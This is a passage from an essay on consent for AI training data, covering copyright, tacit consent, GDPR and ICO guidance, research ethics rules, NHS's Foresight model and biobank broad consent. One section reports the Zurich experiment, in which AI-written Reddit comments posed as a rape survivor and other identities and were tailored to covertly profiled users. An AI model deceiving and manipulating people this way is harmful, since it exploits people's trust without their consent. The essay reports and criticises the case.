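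Bozenhard is right about this, and the forum poster's case is worse than the article's examples. An AI company was willing to pay for a licence because the platform had the right to turn crawlers away. McIntyre's second argument therefore does not help the poster, and it justifies the platform in charging for the poster's answers.

It does little for the novelist either, because a gallery's rule binds visitors but not someone who buys the painting and takes it home. Anthropic bought used print copies and scanned them, so no proprietor was in a position to object. The pirate site's operators had no right to distribute the book, so their permission or refusal was irrelevant.

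Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", creators' responsibility for how they use one another's work. It is partly moral, concerning attribution and respect for other creators, and partly aesthetic, concerning whether they made anything worthwhile out of what they borrowed. People blame a plagiarist, and they praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with the *Odyssey*. They may even ask someone to explain why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes. A model can't give reasons for what it learned, and there is no point in blaming it. Bozenhard argues that this is a morally important difference between human learning and machine training, of the kind McIntyre thought nobody could specify, and that it could justify restricting training without restricting human learning. Creative life depends on people answering for what they borrow, and he fears that those habits will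 decay if no person is responsible for the borrowing.

The difference is real, but the developers who choose what to train on are people who can be held responsible for the borrowing. Bozenhard anticipates this and replies that responsibility may then spread across so many people that there is too much of it to be useful. That seems too pessimistic, since courts regularly hold companies with many employees responsible. A camera can't be held responsible for a photograph, but people don't conclude from this that photographers need the consent of everyone whose style influenced them.

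Even if Bozenhard were right that a model cannot take responsibility for how it uses a novel, that wouldn't by itself give the novelist a right to forbid the use, and he acknowledges that he has yet to work out what property right would follow. His account does give the novelist a good reason to demand that a named person at the company explain the choice of books. It gives the forum poster less, since advice on ignition timing is not really a source of inspiration. But riders on a forum do credit whoever worked out a repair first, and a model trained on the thread usually leaves out the name.

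### Is publishing a way of saying yes?

Developers could avoid all these arguments if publishing something meant agreeing to its use in training. John Gruber, who writes a widely read blog about Apple, holds that it is fair to include public data unless the owner opts out. In *Training AI*, Mantia (2024) quotes Gruber and disagrees, arguing that the "public" in "public web" means that anyone may visit, which doesn't imply that anyone may use what they find. Mantia adds that people constantly post things they don't own. If a fan uploads the novelist's third chapter and never opts out, that doesn't mean the novelist has consented.

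Gruber's view is about which default is fair, and a default can be fair without anybody having consented to it. Silence has to meet stricter conditions to count as tacit consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), imagines a chairman who tells his board that he is moving the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and this counts as everyone's consent because the board members know that they have been asked, they have time and an easy way to object, and objecting won't do them much harm.

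The novelist who published in 2009 didn't know that consent to AI training was a question, and neither did the poster for most of those ten years. Someone who joins a forum in December 2026 very likely knows that AI companies train on public posts, so the argument is stronger for new material than for old. Even so, the newcomer has no easy way to object, because only the platform controls what crawlers may do, and the only sure way to refuse is to stay off the forum.

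According to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels, in many genres, carry a statement on the copyright page that forbids AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but morally they rule out tacit consent for those books, because nobody tacitly agrees to what they have expressly refused. They also weaken the case for tacit consent from novelists who included no statement. Silence can count as consent only if an objection would have been respected, so a developer who trains on both kinds of novel can't cite the silence of novelists who didn't object as consent.

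### The benefit to everyone else

Defenders of training can argue from its results without claiming that anyone agreed to it. Broad training gives a great many people a useful assistant. If developers had to get permission for everything, they would leave out much of what is old, obscure or written by people they can't trace, and only the richest companies could afford the rest. Each contributor loses very little, so on this argument developers should go ahead without consent.

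The claim about rich companies has some support. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) cites a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, that a handful of companies could use their control of training data to distort competition. Techdirt's example is Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI tool for legal research and tried to license material from Westlaw, one of the two services that dominate the field. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had an obvious reason to refuse a competitor, and it did. A right to refuse benefits those who already own a lot of material more than it benefits the forum poster.

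The pro-copyright blog Copyhype replies that nobody asks engineers, chip makers or power companies to work for nothing so that start-ups can compete, and that only authors are told their price threatens the market. This argument for paying authors is hard to rebut, but it is weaker as an argument for requiring their permission. If an engineer declines a job, the company only has to pay to find another, whereas asking permission for every web page may cost more than all the pages are worth.

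Benefit to others can sometimes override a person's refusal. Governments take land for railways on this ground, but they pay the owner, they must show that the line is needed, and the public can ride the trains. A developer who relies on public benefit should expect similar terms. The novelist would no longer be able to refuse, but could still claim payment. The poster, who wrote to help strangers, might be content with a model that strangers can use for free, but much less so with one that charges them $20 a month.

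### What European, British and Indian law require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does not always require consent, though press reports sometimes say it does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidance on legitimate interests on 10 November 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) describe legitimate interests as one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, with no ranking among them. Under the guidelines, a company should not treat this ground as a last resort or choose it because it looks easier.

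A company that relies on legitimate interests has to satisfy three conditions, and should document its reasoning before it uses the data. To use the forum poster's answers, it would first need a lawful, clearly stated and present interest, and building an assistant could well qualify. It would then have to show that no less intrusive method, such as removing usernames, could reasonably achieve the same result. Finally, it would have to weigh its interest against the poster's, considering what the poster could reasonably expect and what harm might follow. The company does this weighing itself, though a regulator or court may later review it.

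The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published in draft in July, recommend that developers leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out some kinds of data, and delete or anonymise personal details as early as possible. Developers may not have to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A person's posts could therefore be in the corpus lawfully without their knowledge.

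The wrist operation raises a separate problem because the GDPR in principle prohibits companies from processing data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other sensitive matters unless a special exception applies. Jameson observes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions neatly fits model development. Under the EDPB's draft, which borrows from a court ruling on search engines, sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident may escape the prohibition, case by case. The processing must resemble a search engine's, and the developer must not have intended to collect the data, must have had little way of knowing beforehand that it would, and must take steps to stop the data from spreading. It is debatable whether training resembles running a search engine, since the two treat a forum so differently.

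People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but they must give reasons specific to their situation, and the company can sometimes override them. This is why Meta's European form asks users to explain their objection. The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI, except where another law requires consent. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, so they would no longer need a reason. Another exception would cover leftover sensitive data if the developer had tried to avoid it and removed what it found. The proposal would in effect create an opt-out system by giving developers a more secure legal basis for training without consent and making it easier for people to refuse.

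Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already concluded that legitimate interests was the only legal ground that could work for training on scraped data. But it thought developers would struggle to rely on that ground unless they became much more open about what they collect, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know*. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Heaton (2026) writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that they will explain more clearly how they train on personal information and make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The ICO plans to check that they do. It accepts that some problems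 remain open, including how people can get their details out of a model already trained on them.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. An Indian company therefore doesn't have to ask before it trains on the forum poster's public answers, including the one about the wrist. On this point the poster has less protection in India than in Europe, even though India's law looks stricter because it has no balancing test.

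Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For work on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable, though crawlers may not notice it in practice. Research institutions may mine works for scientific purposes even when the rights holder objects. Penguin Random House now prints a reservation in its books that cites Article 4(3). If the novelist's publisher does the same, the novelist's refusal has legal force in the EU, though the exception shouldn't cover pirated copies anyway. In *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, Kochetkov (2025) compares the rules in the United States, China, the EU and Britain, and argues for giving authors an explicit right to opt out.

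### What the public and AI practitioners think

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, published in November, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked members of the public and practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Of 212 members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Of 76 practitioners, 64% said no and 31% said yes. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), the public averaged 1.39 and the practitioners 2.21.

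The sample doesn't represent any country's population. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, a survey exchange site and Reddit. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the 90% figure may well be too high for the general public.

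The question also asked about training without "explicit informed consent", and someone who would be satisfied with a clear notice and an easy opt-out could still say no to that. The answers therefore don't show how many people want the full medical standard. More than half of the public group used chatbots in their free time, which suggests that they object more to how companies build these models than to the models themselves.

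Only about eight of these 212 people thought companies should be able to train on public material without asking. This weakens the claim that people agree to training by publishing, because that claim depends on a shared understanding of what publishing permits. The result can't show that training wrongs anyone, since large majorities have been mistaken about ethics before.

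## What does research ethics require, and would AI training meet it?

In their survey, Loakman and Lin asked about training without "explicit informed consent", a phrase from medical research. Researchers don't always need consent from the people they study, though people who use the phrase about AI often assume they do. Under the American rules, a university could train a model on the forum poster's answers without asking. Using the chatbot user's conversations without asking would be harder to justify.

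### Where the standard came from

In August 1947 an American tribunal in Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 Nazi doctors and officials it had tried for medical crimes, including experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", with no exceptions. The judges were responding to experiments in which doctors froze prisoners or infected them with typhus, and they said nothing about studying people's records. Several of the other conditions apply even when the subject consents. For example, the risk must not outweigh the importance of the problem, and the scientist must stop if the experiment looks likely to injure or kill someone.

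Without exceptions, the first condition would rule out research on young children and unconscious patients. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, let guardians consent for people who couldn't, and a 1975 revision added review by an independent committee. The current version also covers identifiable data. Doctors should normally get consent before reusing it, but a committee may approve the research without consent if asking would be impossible or impracticable. An AI developer with billions of documents would want to use that exception.

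The Belmont Report of 1979 followed a scandal around Tuskegee, Alabama, where the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for forty years without treating them or telling them what they had. The report set out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits, and justice requires them to spread the burdens fairly instead of studying whoever is poor and easy to reach. These principles underlie the Common Rule, the regulation that US federal agencies apply to research on people, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

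### What a consent form must contain

Under the Common Rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a consent form must open with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. Researchers must tell people what a reasonable person would want to know, in language they understand, and give them a chance to discuss it. The form can't ask anyone to give up legal rights or to release the researchers from liability for negligence. It must also cover nine points:

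1. that this is research, what it is for, how long the person will take part and what will happen;
2. the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
3. the benefits to the person or to others;
4. any other procedure or treatment that might suit the person better;
5. how far the researchers will keep records confidential;
6. if the risk is more than minimal, whether the person can get compensation or treatment for an injury;
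7. whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
8. that taking part is voluntary, and that people can refuse or stop without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to;
9. whether researchers might remove identifying details and then reuse the data without asking again.

Some studies must give participants further information, such as what happens if they withdraw. Studies that collect blood or tissue may also have to tell donors that someone could profit from their samples, and whether the donors will get a share. The rule does not require this for people who contribute only words.

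ChatGPT's training switch does well on the eighth point, since people can refuse and keep the service. Its label, "Improve the model for everyone", is a poor opening summary because it gives a reason to take part and none to refuse. OpenAI discloses that it may keep chats it has separated from a user's account, which is close to the ninth point. But this disclosure is on a help page, whereas a researcher would have to tell people before they agreed.

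### What an ethics board can do

A reckless study is unacceptable even if the participants consent to it. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most studies before researchers recruit anyone. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It asks whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can and whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks. The board can demand changes to a study, and can suspend or stop one that is harming people.

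The board also checks that subjects are chosen fairly, which no individual subject can do. A ChatGPT user sees only their own settings page, but a board would also see that OpenAI sets the opposite default for business customers. It could then ask why people with free accounts should bear a burden that paying companies don't.

However, IRBs have a narrower job than many critics of AI would like. Under the Common Rule, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An IRB reviewing a language model could consider whether it might leak someone's medical history, but not whether it might put illustrators out of work or draw users away from the motorcycle forum.

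### When researchers can go without consent

An IRB can waive consent altogether if it finds that the research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine check-up, and that the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare. It must also find that the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver and, if they want identifiable data, that they couldn't practicably do it with the identifying details removed. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell people about the study afterwards. A typical case is a study of ten thousand old hospital records, where many of the patients have moved or died.

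Other research doesn't need a waiver because the rule doesn't protect the data it uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), someone whose stored data researchers use counts as a human subject only if the data is private and identifiable, meaning the researcher could readily work out whose it is. The rule doesn't cover research on de-identified data, and it exempts most research on identifiable information that is publicly available.

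Most commercial training is outside the Common Rule because the rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. In 2017 the agencies declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can say that it is only building a product. In 2012 Facebook changed how many cheerful and gloomy posts nearly 700,000 users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. Two of the study's three authors had worked on it at Cornell University, but the university's review board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Whether the rule should cover the use of private data to develop AI is an open question for lawmakers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

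### The chatbot user and the forum poster

Suppose that a federal grant pays for the training and the developers plan to publish what they learn, so that the Common Rule applies.

The chatbot user's conversations are private, because the user had no reason to expect that they would become public. If the conversations come with an account name, or if the details about the job, the knee and the sister make the user easy to identify, the user is a human subject and the developers need consent or a waiver. An IRB might agree that the risk is minimal, but it should be much less willing to agree that asking for consent is impracticable, since the company is in touch with the user most evenings and could put the question on the screen. The company might reply that too few people would say yes, and boards do sometimes accept that a study would fail if only volunteers took part. But if most users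 would refuse when asked plainly, that is a poor reason not to ask them.

The sister is a human subject too, if the conversations identify her. The company has no easy way to reach her, so a board would probably waive her consent more readily than the user's, even though she never chose to talk to a chatbot.

The developers could avoid these questions by removing identifying details before anyone on the project sees the chats. If they then can't readily tell who wrote the chats, they don't need consent from either person. Some commentators doubt that this protects people enough, because AI is making it easier to re-identify them. The Common Rule requires regulators to re-examine every four years what counts as identifiable.

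These rules don't protect the forum poster. Anyone can read the posts, including the one about the wrist operation, so they aren't private and the developers need neither consent nor a waiver. On this point, European data protection law protects the poster more than research ethics does, because it treats health details as sensitive and lets people object.

That result would surprise many people. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018) and found that few had known researchers study public tweets. Most thought researchers should ask first. The rule is a legal minimum, and some internet researchers do ask, but AI training on most of the public web would not break the rules of research ethics.

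### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They told neither the users nor the moderators. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them. Their instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

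An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the committee's advice wasn't binding. The moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, said that the committee had authorised arguments based on users' values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

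The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting, that telling people would have spoiled the experiment, and that society needs to know how well AI can manipulate people. Psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects with an ethics board's approval, if the risk is small and they explain the deception afterwards. But it is hard to see how a board could call the risk small when a machine is posing as a rape survivor to people it has profiled.

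Users objected that they had come to argue with people and ended up in an experiment. The forum's moderators presented OpenAI's approach as more ethical, since it had studied the same subject using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Nobody had asked the posters for permission then either. So these moderators, at least, considered lying to people and manipulating them much worse than copying their old posts.

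The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight is closer to ordinary AI training, because its developers used existing records and didn't interact with patients. It learns to predict the next event in a person's medical history, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records cover 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. Researchers at two London universities trained it inside a secure computing environment, which neither the records nor the model may leave.

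The project did have approval, though not from the bodies many doctors expected. It was part of a research programme on COVID-19 and heart disease, whose published papers cite permission from an NHS research ethics committee to study the whole population's de-identified records without consent. The health minister Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*, told Parliament that independent advisers had reviewed the programme's data agreement many times but not its individual projects, which the programme's own oversight board reviewed. Ten days earlier Merron (2025), in *NHS*, had said that no project could proceed unless NHS England's representative on that board also agreed. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a group that campaigns for medical privacy, argues that Foresight escaped NHS England's normal scrutiny. The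 minister's answers support this on independent review, but they also show that NHS England could have refused the project.

The purpose is harder to defend. The data included family doctors' records that NHS England had gathered for pandemic research. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, has a title about "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" and gives the latest approval date as 22 December 2023. But it also anticipates a single model for all diseases in all individuals. The two aims overlap, because predicting who will fall ill in a pandemic requires knowing about other illnesses. Still, a patient who accepted an emergency use of their records in 2020 might be surprised to find them used for a model of all diseases.

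Patients could only partly opt out. If they had told their family doctor not to share their records, those records were left out, but ZME Science, a science news site, reported that this opt-out didn't cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. England's national opt-out from research uses of health data didn't apply. According to DESIblitz, an online magazine, the NHS said this was because the data was de-identified. medConfidential accepts that pandemic research was exempt from the national opt-out, but doubts that Foresight was pandemic research.

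De-identification was a weak reason for overriding people's refusals. NHS England had replaced names and NHS numbers with codes, but medConfidential points out that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and someone who knew them could use them to find the rest of her record. NHS England's own director of data access conceded that with such rich data nobody could be completely certain that a person couldn't be identified. The researchers had not yet tested whether the model had memorised patients' details. Keeping the model in a secure environment greatly reduces the danger, and chatbots lack this safeguard, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who simply didn't want to take part.

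On 15 May 2025 officials told NHS England's independent data advisers that this use of data was "novel", according to minutes from NHS England (2025). The doctors' bodies that advise on family doctors' records then complained that nobody had told them about it, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May at their request and began a data protection review. The programme could start no new projects under the same agreement, according to minutes of 5 June from NHS England (2025).

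Foresight is still on hold. The review's findings don't appear to be public, and *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's disclosure log, records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. In August 2026 the researchers released a paper on the project. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the paper contains no results from the secure environment, because the team hadn't asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the government has since authorised wider reuse of the pandemic records. A similar project might therefore have a firmer legal basis today, though no patient would have agreed to anything more.

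### Ethics committees for companies

In *AI, big data, and the future of consent* (2021), Adam Andreotta, Nin Kirkham and Marco Rizzi propose that ethics committees review commercial uses of personal data, as they already do in Australia for research on people. They think consent works badly for such data, for much the same reasons that clickwrap often fails. A committee could examine a project in detail on behalf of people who lack the time or knowledge to do it themselves.

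One objection to requiring committee review is that there are far too many projects to review. NHS England's data advisers scheduled seven hours for their meeting on 4 June 2026, and the agenda in *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) included at least five outside requests for data. At that rate, no committee could review every app that keeps a list of its customers. Reviewing the training of large models would be more manageable, because few companies train them and a committee would review each major source of data once, however many people's documents it contained.

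Few committee members could judge how likely a model is to memorise a passage, so committees would also need technical advisers. But they can spot many problems without technical help. At the same June meeting, the advisers opposed a request from Johnson & Johnson's medical devices business, partly because it offered only a general privacy notice and they weren't convinced that the company would gain nothing commercially. They also opposed a request from the analytics company Clarivate, which had asked for very broad data and described the benefits vaguely. A similar committee could have told Foresight's developers to test for memorisation before announcing the model.

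Capture is the most serious objection, because companies would want to choose and pay the reviewers. Foresight's case suggests that even a charity-led research programme may be too lenient with its own projects. In June 2025, NHS England sent its independent advisers the programme's remaining proposals, which the programme's board had already approved. medConfidential reports that the advisers declined to support most of them. They may have been applying stricter standards now that the emergency was over, so their decision doesn't prove that the board was biased, but it is still a good reason to have someone other than the developer appoint the committee.

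The committee would also need the power to reject projects. Zurich's committee could only advise, and NHS England's has the same limit. With outside appointments and binding decisions, the proposal seems workable for private chats and health records, where the risks are highest and the developers are few. It would be a poor substitute for letting people say no, since a committee can approve a project that a particular patient objects to, as Foresight's reviewers did for everyone who had used the national opt-out.

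## How does broad consent in biobanks work, and where has it failed?

A biobank volunteer agrees once to a broad kind of research, and a committee then decides which studies may go ahead. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes biobanks as organised collections of biological material and related data, kept under defined governance for research. UK Biobank, one of the largest, recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and holds their blood, urine, genome sequences and health records.

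### Why biobanks stopped asking about each study

A biobank collects samples before anyone has thought of most of the studies that will use them. A volunteer who gave blood in 2007 couldn't have agreed to a particular study from 2024, because nobody could have described it.

The biobank could ask volunteers for specific consent, meaning consent to one described study, each time. In 2024 about 3,000 projects held data downloaded from UK Biobank, according to the inquiry report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Asking 500,000 people about each project would take 1.5 billion requests. Each volunteer would have 3,000 decisions to make, or nearly three a day over three years, the maximum length of the projects' contracts. In spring 2026 UK Biobank took ten days to send one message to the 425,000 or so participants it could still contact. At that pace, 3,000 rounds would take 82 years,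 though a better mailing system would be much faster.

In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) add that people who don't answer consent requests may differ from those who do, which would bias the results. They also expect that some volunteers would tire of the requests and drop out, and that others would agree out of habit. Habitual agreement would bring back the main problem with clickwrap.

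### From specific to blanket consent

| Model | What the person agrees to | When the biobank asks again | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | Before every new study | Far too many requests |
| Tiered | Categories the person picks, such as cancer research | When a study falls outside those categories | Many studies don't fit one category |
| Broad | A defined range of research under stated rules and oversight | When a use falls outside that range | Nobody can describe the future studies |
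| Dynamic | Whatever the person has chosen on a digital platform | As often as the person has chosen | People must stay reachable and interested |
| Blanket | Any future use | Never | There is no limit to enforce |

Some ethicists propose a mixture called meta-consent, in which people choose how they want to be asked about each kind of research. A volunteer might give broad consent to publicly funded health studies but want a separate request for anything with military applications. Mikkelsen and colleagues object that research projects rarely fit a single category. A university project may have a corporate partner and a laboratory abroad, making it unclear which of the volunteer's instructions apply.

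Broad and blanket consent are also less distinct than the table suggests. *'It is an entrustment'* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) uses "broad consent" to mean permission for any kind of future research, provided that suitable governance is in place. On that definition, the two differ only in oversight, so a biobank with a vague purpose and a weak oversight committee effectively has blanket consent.

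### What limits a broad consent

UK Biobank's consent form restricts research to preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and promoting health. A committee reviews researchers' applications, and UK Biobank publishes a list of approved projects. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can choose whether to only end contact or also have their data and samples deleted. In its governance framework, UK Biobank promised to seek further consent for anything outside the original agreement.

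The right to withdraw protects volunteers less than it seems to. UK Biobank can't remove a person's data from finished studies. A volunteer who develops dementia loses the ability to withdraw, but the consent form allows research to continue "even after my incapacity or death". Barn points out that volunteers would have to keep checking the list of projects to know whether they wanted to leave, and projects are listed only after approval.

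American regulators added broad consent to the Common Rule in a revision that researchers have had to follow since 2019. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, explain that it covers only the storage and reuse of identifiable information or samples, so a trial of a new drug still needs specific consent. Under section 46.116(d), the form must cover risks, benefits, confidentiality, the right to refuse and whom to contact, as an ordinary consent form does. It must also tell people:

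- what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that researchers actually do;
- what information or samples researchers might use, whether anyone might share them, and what kinds of institution might receive them;
- how long the institution may keep and use them, which can be indefinitely;
- that they won't hear about individual studies, if that is the case, and might have refused some of them;
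- that they may not receive results that matter to their health.

Where relevant, the form must also cover profit from the samples, as ordinary consent forms do, and whether researchers may sequence the donor's whole genome. The statement that donors might have refused some of the studies is unusually candid and would be very odd in a chatbot's terms of service.

If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive consent for researchers to use that person's identifiable data. But SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, pointed out in its *Recommendations for Broad Consent Guidance* (2017) that researchers can still use the data if they remove the identifying details. The rule also gives researchers a reason never to ask, because a board can still waive consent for people who had no chance to refuse. SACHRP worried that this incentive would grow if silence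 counted as refusal, so it recommended counting only an express "no". It also expected few institutions to adopt broad consent fully, because they would have to track every yes and no for a lifetime.

Doctors also have an international standard, which the World Medical Association adopted in 2002 and revised in 2016 as the *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks*. Under the Declaration, consent to multiple and indefinite uses is valid only if people have been told about the purpose, the risks, the kind of data, the rules of access, the protection of privacy and the governance arrangements. The American list doesn't include governance, so an American biobank can obtain legally effective broad consent without telling volunteers who will decide which studies go ahead, which is what they most need to know if they are leaving those decisions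 to someone else.

The Declaration isn't binding by itself, and its text may soon change. The World Medical Association's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) lists advances in AI and genomics among the reasons for a new revision, and reports on the third expert meeting, held in Vatican City in June. The association has since listed *The Fifth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration*.

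### Consenting to the rules

Defenders of broad consent argue that people can consent to a system of governance without knowing which studies it will approve. In a drug trial, most of the danger comes from the drug, so volunteers need to know about that particular trial. Once a blood sample is in a freezer, the physical danger is over. Mikkelsen and colleagues say that the remaining risks are leaks of personal information and research that offends the donor's values, and that both depend more on how the biobank is run than on any single study. A volunteer therefore learns more about these risks from a description of the biobank's security and policies than from 3,000 study summaries. Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent only if it comes with strong ethical review and continuing communication.

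Tindana and colleagues reached a similar position from research in Navrongo, Ghana, and Kilifi, Kenya. They describe donors as entrusting their samples to an institution. Unlike someone who receives a gift and may do as they like with it, the institution takes on duties to use the samples responsibly and to bring some benefit back to the community.

The philosopher Heather Widdows and her co-authors object that broad consent can't be informed consent, because neither the biobank nor the volunteer knows what the research will be. They add that genetic data reveals things about the volunteer's relatives, who haven't consented.

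Broad consent can be informed even if volunteers don't understand each study, contrary to the objection, because people often authorise someone else to make decisions they can't foresee. A man who gives his daughter power of attorney doesn't know which bills she will pay or whether she will sell the house, but his consent is valid if he understands the powers he is granting. He hasn't authorised a stranger to whom she passes the job, and a change in who runs a biobank, or in the rules volunteers accepted, can undo broad consent for the same reason. An AI developer that relied on broad consent would face the same limits.

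This answer doesn't help a volunteer who firmly objects to one kind of research. Someone who thinks it's wrong to select embryos for intelligence will object just as much even if a good committee approved the study.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known case of researchers going beyond the purpose they had given for a study involved the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon. The tribe had very high rates of diabetes and asked for help. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University in the hope of learning why the rates were so high. Amy Harmon told their story in the *New York Times* article *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* (2010).

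The researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account that they originated in the canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the studies in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. Members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining blood. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid.

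The researchers had a signed, broad consent form for a study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", which arguably include schizophrenia. But donors say they thought they were agreeing to diabetes research. The migration study went beyond even the written form. It also affected members who had never given blood, because it concerned the whole tribe's origins.

The current American rule would have helped only a little. A reasonable person who agreed to research on medical disorders would hardly expect a study of migration, so the broad consent wouldn't cover it. But researchers could still remove the donors' names and do the study without asking them.

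### Insurers, ancestry tests and embryos

UK Biobank's volunteers also signed a broad consent form, and most of the disputes since have been about how they understood it. UK Biobank told them in an information leaflet that insurers would not receive any individual's information. Many people thought this meant insurers would get no data at all, but UK Biobank meant that insurers would get no data that identified anyone. The *Observer* reported in 2023 that insurance companies had used the data. UK Biobank replied that volunteers had agreed to health research in the public interest by approved researchers from every type of commercial organisation.

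Barn finds the form and leaflets misleading because they explained commercial use with the example of companies "looking for new treatments". A volunteer would have had to think of research by insurers unprompted to ask about it. UK Biobank could have dealt with this by adding one sentence to the leaflet, and it had less excuse than most organisations for the omission, because people had raised insurance research when it consulted them on its early plans.

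Barn's further claim, that insurers' research may fall outside UK Biobank's purpose, is harder to establish. UK Biobank says that predicting disease more accurately serves public health. Barn fears that insurers will use such predictions to raise premiums or turn people away. A single study could have both effects, and "the promotion of health" is too vague to determine whether it should go ahead. UK Biobank has taken clearer positions on some other uses. It once said that an application from the tobacco industry was almost certain to fail, and it forbids "race science".

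23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers, obtained UK Biobank data twice in 2022. It filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and Barn thinks the assets for sale plausibly included tools built with volunteers' data. As with Character.AI's chats, a buyer people had never heard of could acquire something derived from data they had entrusted to another organisation.

The embryo scores are the most troubling example. In 2015 a researcher obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits such as height, body mass index and cognitive ability. The researcher later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which scores IVF embryos from their DNA, using a method whose developers had trained it on data from almost all of UK Biobank's volunteers. Genomic Prediction says it now screens only for disease. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access to the data in 2023. Undercover reporters found it claiming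 that its methods could give parents a child with a gain of "more than six IQ points".

Specific consent would probably not have prevented the first of these uses. A 2015 consent form would have described a study of the genetics of complex traits, and many volunteers would have signed it. Once findings are published, nobody can control what others do with them. Heliospect's case is different because it applied for access to the data, so the reviewers had a chance to ask what it intended to sell.

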